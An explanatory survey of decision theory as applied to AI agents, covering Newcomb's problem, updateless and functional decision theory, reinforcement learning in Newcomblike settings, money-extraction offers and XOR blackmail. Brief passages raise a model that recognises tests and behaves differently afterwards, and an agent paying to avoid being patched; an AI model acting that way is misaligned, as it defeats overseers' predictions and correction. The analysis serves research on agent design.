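An ordinary causal graph has a node for the agent's action but none for the rule that produced it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanised causal graphs, which give every ordinary variable a second node for its mechanism, meaning how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of an action is the agent's decision rule.

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on an icy strip of three squares, with cheese usually on the right. Pushing the mouse left once sets its action but doesn't change its decision rule. Moving the cheese to the left in every trial changes the mechanism that places the cheese, and a mouse that can learn will change its rule in response. The graph therefore has an arrow from that mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't influence each other,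 but Kenton and colleagues drop that assumption.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, apply the idea to Newcomb's problem. The agent's decision rule influences the mechanism behind the forecast, and through it the forecast itself. Leaving out that intermediate step, the graph is

prediction ← decision rule → action

with further arrows from the prediction and the action to the payoff. The decision rule is a confounder, like severity in the hospital, which is why conditioning on the action and intervening on it give different answers. But the agent can also intervene on the rule, which leaves both arrows in place:

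E(payoff | do(rule = one box)) = $990,000

E(payoff | do(rule = both boxes)) = $11,000

This calculation is purely causal, yet it gives the same numbers as conditioning did. So anyone asking whether an agent should condition or intervene also has to say whether the agent is choosing an action or a rule.

Intervening on the rule can give a different answer from conditioning on it. Suppose the gene in the smoking lesion works by shaping people's decision rules. Intervening on the rule then cuts the arrow from the gene to the rule, so the agent's probability of cancer is 0.175 whether or not it smokes, and it chooses to smoke. An agent that intervenes on its rule can therefore take one box and also smoke, a combination many people find attractive.

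The result depends on the predictor responding to the agent's rule. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge point out in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) that the effect of an intervention on a group of agents depends on which of them know about it before choosing their policies. If someone changed the agent's rule after the predictor had filled the box, the agent would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes.

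When the agent stands in front of the boxes, its rule is already in place, so it is unclear why it should reason as if it were choosing one. A developer does choose the rule, because training sets it before the forecast is made. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, the training process is usually an agent, and the frozen policy it produces usually isn't. The distinction is less clear for a language model that can read a description of the payoffs and change its answer.

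### Decision-rule nodes and regime indicators

Kenton and colleagues note that other researchers have called mechanism variables "regime indicators" and that Dawid once called them "parameter variables". When Dawid and Constantinou let F range over whole strategies, F served much the same purpose as a decision-rule node. The clinic that forecast the hospital's policy was also a Newcomb predictor, though the example involved patients instead of money.

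Unlike F, a decision-rule node can have a probability, but this matters little for the calculation above, which sets the rule anyway. The important difference is that a mechanised graph lets the modeller draw an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction. Dawid requires that F not influence variables that exist before the decision, including the prediction, so under his approach the agent takes both boxes.

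An experiment could show whether the causal diagram should include the arrow. To estimate the effect of an action, MacDermott and colleagues would find similar agents facing the same problem and randomly assign them actions in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. To estimate the effect of a decision rule, they would randomly assign rules instead. A developer could do this with learned policies by training several models differently and letting the predictor examine each one. Randomising actions would favour taking both boxes, while randomising rules would favour taking one, and both results would be correct.

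### When the agent can see the million

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million.

An agent that looks at a full box and then conditions on what it sees has nothing left to learn from its action. Evidential and causal theory now agree that it should take both. But an agent that would do this rarely sees a full box, and its expected payoff is

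0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that would leave the $1,000 when the box is full, and take it when the box is empty, can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Either kind of agent would gladly bind itself to the second policy if it could do so before the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it chooses a decision rule without first conditioning on what the agent has observed, which has the same effect as having made such a commitment. They sort decision theories by this property and by how they calculate expected utility:

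| Theory | How it evaluates a choice | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the action and observations | One | Both |
| Causal | Intervenes on the action, given observations | Both | Both |
| Updateful functional | As causal, but with logical causation | One | Both |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the rule | One | One |
| Updateless causal | Intervenes on the rule | One | One |
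| Functional | As updateless causal, but with logical causation | One | One |

The last two theories come apart when the agent faces a copy of itself, which a later section covers.

Updateless agents do well on average, but they sometimes have to act against their current interests. Such an agent leaves the extra $1,000 even when it can see the million and knows that it would lose nothing by taking both. Barnett, who defends a policy-based causal theory with this feature, considers it a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. Critics see an agent giving up $1,000 to match a prediction that has already earned it the million. Average performance seems the better guide for a developer choosing which policy to train, provided that predictors will actually examine the policy.

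The transparent version can also be incoherent. Suppose an agent takes both boxes when it sees the million and only one when it doesn't. If the predictor fills the box only when it forecasts that the agent will actually take one box, every forecast will be wrong, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about such an agent.

To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues propose a test that requires an accurate forecast to depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its action. If the agent sees the result of the forecast, an arrow runs from the prediction to the action, so an arrow back would create a loop. The version described above passes because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. It will correctly forecast that the contrary agent would take both boxes, so it will leave the box empty. With a language model, someone could make this forecast by prompting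 the model with a description of a full box.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. If the predictor also runs that function, or something close enough to it, the agent should choose the output it wants both itself and the predictor to compute. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the theory as a version of causal decision theory in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an action and uses a logical notion of causation. Under this notion, changing what a piece of code computes changes the result wherever that code runs.

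Such a change is hard to interpret. A deterministic program's code and inputs allow only one output, so a different output is mathematically impossible. If we suppose one anyway, it isn't clear which other facts should change with it. For example, if a program that adds 2 and 2 had returned 5, would a different program for addition have done the same?

MacDermott and colleagues accept that people can often imagine such cases but say that nobody has explained, even in principle, how an agent could learn the answers from observation and experiment. Randomly assigning actions or rules won't help, because no experimenter can assign a different value to a mathematical function. They think the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causation.

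MacDermott and colleagues find that the physical and logical graphs are the same in Newcomb's problem, so an agent that intervenes on its physical decision rule already takes one box without needing a separate logical graph. They also suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because it needs only conditional probabilities. The two theories seem to disagree only in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers regard as badly specified.

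Barnett likewise keeps the ordinary notion of causation and changes what the agent chooses. This approach seems safer for engineering because a developer can identify a trained policy and the process used to inspect it.

### How the predictor makes its forecast

Neal, a statistician, argues that the debate has lasted 57 years because people rarely ask how the predictor works. Neal thinks causal decision theory always gives the right answer, but that the answer is sometimes to take only one box.

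The first kind of predictor sorts people into categories and knows how each category tends to choose. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Predicting each group's majority choice would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If the predictor sometimes guesses "one box" at random for members of the first group, it can reach 77% for both. This requires no exotic technology, and 77% is far above the 50.05% at which the two theories start to disagree.

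The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a similar experiment in 1992. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier choices and had a good record of predicting this one. The program did not exist, and the stakes were about a dollar. Of the participants, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices, but they chose it using data from the same 40 people.

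Neal holds that an agent facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Its choice and the forecast have common causes, such as upbringing or reading. For any particular set of causes, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent doesn't need to know which causes are at work.

In what Neal calls the impersonal version, the predictor looks only at what most of a population does. Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of people in your city take one box. The opaque box is full for everyone in the first case and empty for everyone in the second. If you think you are typical, conditioning on your choice gives an expected $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. Yet within any one city, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because they are more likely to live in a city where most people take one box.

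The second kind of predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. The agent must then allow for the possibility that its choice is the one that determines what goes in the box. If it gives this a probability of 1/2, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

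Even a probability of about 0.1% would favour taking only one box. The argument also requires that a simulated agent wants the real one to get the money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if the simulated agent didn't, since the two have nearly identical thoughts.

If the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority, the best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.9998. This policy earns only eight cents more on average than always one-boxing, but it shows that a real agent and its simulations needn't make the same choice.

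Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person this well, but notes that it would be easy to copy an AI on a digital computer and run the copy first in the same artificial environment. Neal leaves open whether an AI should make the same choice that a person should. Both kinds of predictor exist for language models. Forecasting behaviour from training data resembles prediction by category, and running the finished model on realistic conversations, as the OpenAI researchers did, resembles simulation.

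The simulation argument applies to such a model only if the model can't distinguish a test from the real decision and its goals include results outside its own conversation. Training may produce neither condition. A model that could recognise tests might one-box in them and two-box afterwards, which would make the predictor's forecasts unreliable.

### What reinforcement learning converges to

Developers usually reward an agent and see what it learns, rather than building in a decision theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what happens when rewards depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its actions in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*.

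The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company randomly assigns the car to drive carefully or aggressively each day, and other drivers don't know which it is doing. Careful driving will probably look better, because it prevents accidents and makes trips only slightly longer. But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that the cars always give way, and start cutting them off. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

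Bell and colleagues call these environments Newcomblike decision processes. They differ from the usual model of reinforcement learning in that the policy itself, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses, can affect both the rewards and what happens next. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows those probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the expected rewards are

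E(reward | one box, p) = 10p

E(reward | both boxes, p) = 5 + 10p

For any given policy, taking both boxes is better by 5. The average reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues analyse value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner settled on one-boxing while still occasionally trying both boxes. It would get about 10 for one box and about 15 for both, so it would switch. As it switched, the predictor would stop filling the opaque box, and the rewards would fall to about 0 and 5. Taking both boxes would still give the higher reward, so the learner would keep doing so and get about 5 each time, instead of the 10 or so it got from one-boxing.

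In philosophical decision theory, a policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided its value estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates. If the policy were not ratifiable, some other action would have a higher reward, and the learner would eventually discover this and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

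The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. If the learner stops exploring, it only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so a learner could get stuck on one-boxing because it no longer tries two-boxing. A developer couldn't rely on this outcome, because it would be down to luck.

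### Whether the predictor sees the draw

If the predictor forecasts the action itself, the agent learns to take one box instead of two. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time, even when the agent is exploring. The agent's average rewards will then approach $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Bell and colleagues mention in a footnote that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. This may explain the result in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), where unmodified algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in a Newcomb-style problem.

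The algorithm can be the same in both versions. If the predictor can't foresee exploration, trying an action at random works like an intervention. If the predictor can foresee it, the learner's averages are conditional probabilities that include what the action reveals about the forecast. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, since someone who has an agent's source code can work out the probability of each action without knowing which one it will draw. But computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a predictor who also copied the seed could foresee the draw.

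### Policies that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the agent's probabilities, but a learner may not reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has forecast which of two cities the agent will be in and is waiting there. The agent gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. A common type of learner picks the action that seems best, except for occasional random exploration. It can't converge to this policy because it always strongly favours one city.

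Softmax learners do better because they choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated reward. A "temperature" setting controls how random their choices are. Bell and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo, which makes going there two-thirds of the time the best policy. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

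Even slow cooling doesn't always lead to convergence. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose them equally often, and proved that a softmax learner will almost surely never converge. Learning pushes its policy away from the even mixture when it gets close. They found similar behaviour in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with losses ten times as large as wins. In their simulations, softmax learners and learners that mostly play their current favourite both moved from one favourite to the next, and the second type stayed with each one for longer and longer. They believe that neither type ever settles in this game, but haven't proved it.

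This is a problem for self-prediction too. If a learner's policy keeps cycling, its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next.

### Training the policy as a whole

Learners that assign values to entire policies learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem, because their expected payoff, 5 + 5p, rises with the probability p of one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. They leave open how practical this would be, since there are far more policies than actions.

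Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Bell and colleagues leave these for future research, but a short calculation suggests that the usual form has the same weakness. It raises the probability of whichever action earned more, and ignores the effect of that change on the rewards themselves. In the example above, its estimate of the benefit of raising p is

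10p − (5 + 10p) = −5

whereas the true benefit is +5, the slope of 5 + 5p. So the method would train the agent to take both boxes, unless the predictor could foresee individual actions.

The source of the reward can also affect which decision theory describes the agent's behaviour. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the score it gets from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and Oesterheld works out which one describes the agent's behaviour in which situations. For example, an overseer who can't see into the opaque box and scores actions only by their effects will give two-boxing the higher score whatever the predictor did.

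In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study a related class of environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent must reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average across many of these environments, and propose using them to measure that ability.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

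An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets an agent leave some hypotheses without probabilities. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those hypotheses. After each observation, it keeps track of the value it would have received in the histories it has ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. Updateless theories have a similar aim.

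Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind for simple one-step problems and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α read that probability and predicted one-boxing with probability

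p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The expected reward is $10 times this probability, plus $1 when the agent takes both boxes. It therefore changes with p at a rate of 10 × (2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent followed the best policy, one-boxing above that accuracy and two-boxing below it. Aryal and colleagues report that it also behaved optimally in Death in Damascus.

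The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Any planner that had the same information and compared whole policies would have reached the same answer. The result supports evaluating policies instead of actions, but provides little evidence about the value of worst-case reasoning.

Another experiment did involve learning. The agent chose between two arms, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with one. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true world:

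| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most disasters without having to guess how common risky worlds were, but its caution significantly hurt its performance when nearly all worlds were safe. The comparison in the third row is rather unfair to the Bayesian agent, which started out believing almost the exact opposite of the truth. A Bayesian agent that started with even odds would probably have avoided the trap too, because a single catastrophe is so damaging. Since nobody in this experiment predicts the agent's policy, it remains to be shown that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn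 to take one box from experience.

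## Offers made by someone who can predict the agent

An agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem still gains $1,000, and its defenders can blame the predictor for offering it so little. That defence is harder to use when the agent ends up poorer than if it had declined the offer. A predictor who wants the agent's money can cause such a loss whether the agent treats its actions as interventions or as evidence, but each kind of agent requires a different kind of offer.

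### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, call the first kind the adversarial offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

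Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That makes the corresponding box worth at least $1.50. An agent that treats its purchase as an intervention doesn't change its opinion of the contents when it considers buying, so it expects a profit and buys.

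But the box it takes contains money only if the seller was wrong. Her average profit is

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

An agent that conditions on buying uses the same 0.25, so it values either box at $0.75 and declines. The causal buyer reaches the same valuation as soon as it has paid, because the purchase is then a past event and counts as evidence.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing it only on average. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer forecasts its own Tuesday purchase as it would any other event, expects to lose $0.25, and pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by turning down both the cancellation and the boxes.

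### Deliberating, tossing a coin and refusing to guess

This buyer acts on the opinions it had before it started deliberating. Some causal theorists think it should deliberate for longer, using a procedure that Soares and Levinstein (2017) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. When an option looks good, the agent becomes more confident that it will choose that option, treats that as evidence about the prediction, and recalculates until nothing changes.

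A buyer who leans towards box 1 realises that the seller probably foresaw this and put the money in box 2, so the buyer starts to lean towards box 2 instead. It stops shifting when it thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box. Each box then looks worth $1.50, which is more than the $1 price, so the buyer still wants one. If the seller can foresee the final pick 75% of the time, the buyer loses $0.25 on average, as before. If she can't foresee it at all, the buyer finds the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average.

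In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a deliberative theory on which a rational agent stays undecided between the boxes. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision ends, the agent makes a profit and does better than an evidential agent. If the predictor can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz then relies on the intuition that buying nothing is better than buying a box, which seems right but doesn't follow from the calculation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends another deliberative theory to unstable problems, where it may also fail to give a firm answer.

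An unpredictable coin would protect the buyer, but a causal agent won't pay for one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses Arif Ahmed's version of the problem with Death and the two cities, in which the traveller can spend $1 on a coin that Death can't predict. The traveller values survival at $1,000 and is sure to die without the coin. But whatever the traveller believes about Death's location, one of the cities looks worth at least $500, and the coin looks worth $499 after subtracting its price. In the adversarial offer, a coin would improve the buyer's average result by $0.75, but a buyer who thinks each box is worth $1.50 would pay nothing for it.

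Even a free coin isn't enough to protect a causal agent from such offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the agent never strictly prefers tossing it, so it might just as well break ties alphabetically, which is easy to predict. A seller who can watch the buyer could also empty both boxes whenever she sees a toss. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a causal agent wouldn't do it.

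Language models usually choose by random sampling, so a seller who doesn't know the seed can't be sure which box a model will pick. A model that picked each box exactly half the time would be safe, but training is unlikely to produce that balance. Suppose the model picks box 1 55% of the time. The seller can predict box 1 every time and put $2.10 in box 2. A causal agent must still think that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, and the seller makes an average of 5.5 cents per sale. In general, she can profit from any accuracy above one half by choosing the right prize.

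Another reply, that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own acts while it is deciding, doesn't help here, because the calculation uses only the buyer's beliefs about a prediction the seller made yesterday. On Monday, refusing to forecast its own purchase leaves the buyer slightly worse off, because it then has no reason to pay $0.20 and goes on to lose $0.25.

The buyer could go further and use several sets of probabilities for the contents of the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an agent that does this and judges each option by the least favourable set. Each box is probably empty under at least one set, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set.

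This reply is the only one that works against a seller who can predict everything the buyer does, but it makes the agent too cautious elsewhere. If a seller who couldn't predict the agent had put $3 in one of the boxes, and the agent had no idea which, the agent would refuse both unless it could toss a coin.

### Whether losing money shows a mistake

Causal and evidential decision theory both sometimes advise an agent to pay to restrict its later choices. A causal agent will pay to commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but not afterwards. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) gives an evidential counterpart, in which experimenters will reveal what is in Newcomb's opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent pays because it knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside, and that a good predictor would have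 foreseen this.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that such reversals needn't be irrational, because between the two decisions the agent loses its influence over the prediction or learns what is in the box. But nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction was already in place on Monday, and the buyer's opinion changes only because the purchase is now a present act rather than a future one.

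Schwarz thinks it is reasonable to pay the $0.20 if you know that you will otherwise do something stupid on Tuesday. In defending the payment this way, Schwarz concedes that the Tuesday purchase is a mistake.

A better answer from causal theorists is that the seller doesn't treat all customers alike. She puts $3 in each box when she expects someone to decline, so an evidential agent usually declines to buy either box when both would have earned it $2. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about a related puzzle by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in which the predictor leaves less money for causal agents.

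How much this complaint matters depends on whether the seller's prediction would have been different if the agent had been given a different decision theory, a question Sjölander asks about Newcomb's problem. If the prediction would have stayed the same, the evidential agent loses money by declining. If it would have changed, an agent switched to a theory that recommends buying would have bought an empty box, at least most of the time. The prediction clearly would have changed if the seller makes it by running the agent's code.

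The adversarial offer needs very little predictive accuracy, and people are fairly predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could set up such offers. Neal argues that a related two-step problem, Newcomb insurance, is possible only if the predictor can simulate the agent's thoughts. If the agent is software, simulating it by running a copy is routine.

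Anyone who can predict a causal agent has a motive to sell it boxes, whereas nobody gains by putting an agent in Newcomb's problem. It is therefore of little use to a developer to hold that buying is rational and that rational agents simply lose money in this situation, though that position may be consistent.

### A letter about termites

The second offer comes from an example about AI. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), the target is an AI that trades shares, and the sender is a researcher who has its source code. Soares and Levinstein later replaced the AI with a homeowner.

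The homeowner has heard a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the owner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

- there are no termites, and the owner will pay
- there are termites, and the owner won't pay

In the letter, the sender explains the procedure and asks for the money. Philosophers call this XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the name in *termite dilemma* because this isn't blackmail in the usual sense, since the sender didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to.

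Suppose the owner initially assigns a 1% probability to termites and the predictor is never wrong. After receiving the letter, an evidential agent conditions on each action. Paying implies that there are no termites and the total cost is $1,000, while refusing implies that there are termites and the cost is $1,000,000, so the agent pays. A causal agent assigns termites the same probability whether it pays or refuses, so it expects paying to cost $1,000 more and refuses.

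Before any letter arrives, the expected costs of the two policies are

pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer $1,000 in every case, which would make the first figure $11,000. But a payer who has termites never gets the letter. For 10,000 homeowners of each type, the results are:

| Policy | Letters received | Average loss of recipients | Average loss of all owners |
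|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 9,900 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 100 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

In each row, one hundred houses have termites, so the policy affects only who hears from the predictor. The letter is a common effect of the termites and the forecast, so receiving it makes each informative about the other, just as Muggsy's height linked his two genes in Stern's example.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. At 99% accuracy, an owner who has received the letter puts the probability of termites at about 0.01% given that they pay and 50% given that they refuse. With these stakes, an accuracy of about 51.3% is enough to make an evidential agent pay.

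### What an evidential agent can reply

Soares and Levinstein chose the letter example partly because the tickle defence, which helped in the smoking lesion, doesn't help here. The owner can know every desire and inclination that goes into the decision and still not know what they will decide. While that is uncertain, the final choice is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and so about the termites. Christiano accepted this kind of exception to his argument about conditioning on all of a decision's inputs.

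An evidentialist could also defend paying by comparing the recipients' losses. Those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so the old taunt, "why ain'cha rich?", seems to favour paying. But refusers do better if we count everyone, including people who receive no offer. That is surely the right comparison when choosing how an agent should behave, since payers do better among recipients only by adding thousands of healthy houses to the group.

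Isaacs and Levinstein make the same point with a case that has no outside predictor. A prisoner's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

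If he is the sort of person who pays, he may have paid for the red light in front of him, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In one version of the case, his probability of torture is 0.867 if he pays and 0.90 if he doesn't. An evidential agent therefore pays, although the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on the light. People who pay are tortured exactly as often as everyone else, and end up a dollar or two poorer. A language model is in a rather similar position if it starts each session with no memory of the last and predicts that it will respond the same way every time.

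The evidentialist's best reply is to choose a policy before the evidence arrives. The probability of termites is 1% given either policy, so the agent compares an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and refuses. An agent that follows this updateless evidential theory also one-boxes even when it can see the million.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing among policies. A policy can tell the agent to do whatever it would have done after updating on its observations, so an agent that chooses among policies can always copy one that updates first, but not the reverse. The drawback is the same as with the transparent boxes. An agent that refuses to pay and receives the letter knows that its house has termites, and that agents who pay after receiving the letter never have them, but it must still refuse.

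### When an adversary has the weights

The two exploits depend on opposite habits. The seller profits from an agent that ignores what its purchase reveals, and the letter writer from one that acts on what its payment reveals. Choosing a policy avoids both, but only if the agent also recognises that the prediction depends on the policy:

| How the agent chooses | Adversarial offer | Termite letter |
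|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on its action | Buys | Refuses |
| Conditions on its action | Declines | Pays |
| Chooses a policy but treats the prediction as fixed | Buys | Refuses |
| Chooses a policy and lets the prediction depend on it | Declines | Refuses |

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal agent of the third type. On Monday it plans for both days and sees that turning down both offers is better than paying to cancel, so it avoids the certain loss. If there is no Monday offer, it still buys a box.

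The agent could instead follow the plan it would have made before the prediction, but it isn't clear how far back to go. Suppose it goes back to its first decision in the story, which was whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor scanned its brain. It would then one-box in Newcomb's problem because it had that earlier choice. A graph with an arrow from the policy to the prediction, like the one MacDermott and colleagues use for Newcomb's problem, avoids this arbitrariness.

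The policy matters even more when the threat is real. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each, unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, causal and evidential agents both pay. The researcher releases it only when confident of being paid, so an agent with a policy of refusing never faces the demand. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent that pays as a tempting target. But refusing is a good policy only against people who respond to it, since it costs $50 million more than paying if the researcher releases the virus regardless.

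The timing of the theft also matters. Suppose the researcher steals the AI's original code, and the AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides. The AI should bind itself to refuse to pay, since the researcher can work out from the original code that it would do so. But an agent that treats its present choice as an intervention reasons that the researcher is studying a separate copy, whose decision it can't affect. If it expects that copy not to rewrite itself, it thinks the virus is coming anyway and wants to remain able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid being patched to refuse.

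A developer can train a learned policy to refuse payment, preferably before anyone obtains the weights. Retraining the model after a theft is riskier, because a thief who still relies on the old weights will wrongly predict that the model will pay. The thief will then release the virus, and the retrained model will refuse to pay.

An adversary who has only the training data is in a weaker position, since forecasts made from data alone can be badly wrong. But the adversary may be able to use the data to train a similar model and test the offer on it.

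Ordinary training may not produce the policy that refuses the termite letter. Suppose an agent learns from repeated letters, and the predictor can foresee each action, including random exploration. After a letter, an agent that pays always loses $1,000 and one that refuses always loses $1,000,000, so an algorithm that compares average rewards after a letter will learn to pay. This comparison leaves out the occasions on which a refuser would have received no letter. A developer could instead compare whole policies by their average cost over every episode, including those without a letter. A comment on the forum post *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* makes the related claim that standard Bayesian learners fail to reach the best behaviour in repeated XOR blackmail, while infra-Bayesian learners succeed.

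## The choice between five and ten dollars: an agent that predicts what it will do

An agent can get into trouble by predicting itself, even without another predictor like the seller of boxes or the sender of the termite letter. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should obviously take the ten. In MIRI's version of their essay, Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that reasons correctly about its own program can end up taking the five.

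### A proof that ten dollars is worth nothing

Let A be the agent's output and U the payoff. The world simply pays whatever the agent outputs, so U = A. The agent knows both its own program and the world's. Its program spends a long time looking for proofs of two statements,

if A = 5 then U = x

if A = 10 then U = y

where x is greater than y. If the program finds such proofs, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten by default.

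One would expect the search to fail, because ten pays ten. But consider this sentence, P:

if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0

In logic, an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The agent can therefore reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the search will reach.
2. The program will then take the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The world will pay 5, so the first half of P is true.
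4. The agent won't take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

This doesn't yet establish P, since it only tells us what would follow from a proof. Löb's theorem supplies the rest. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. The agent has just proved that conditional, so P is provable. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the five dollars.

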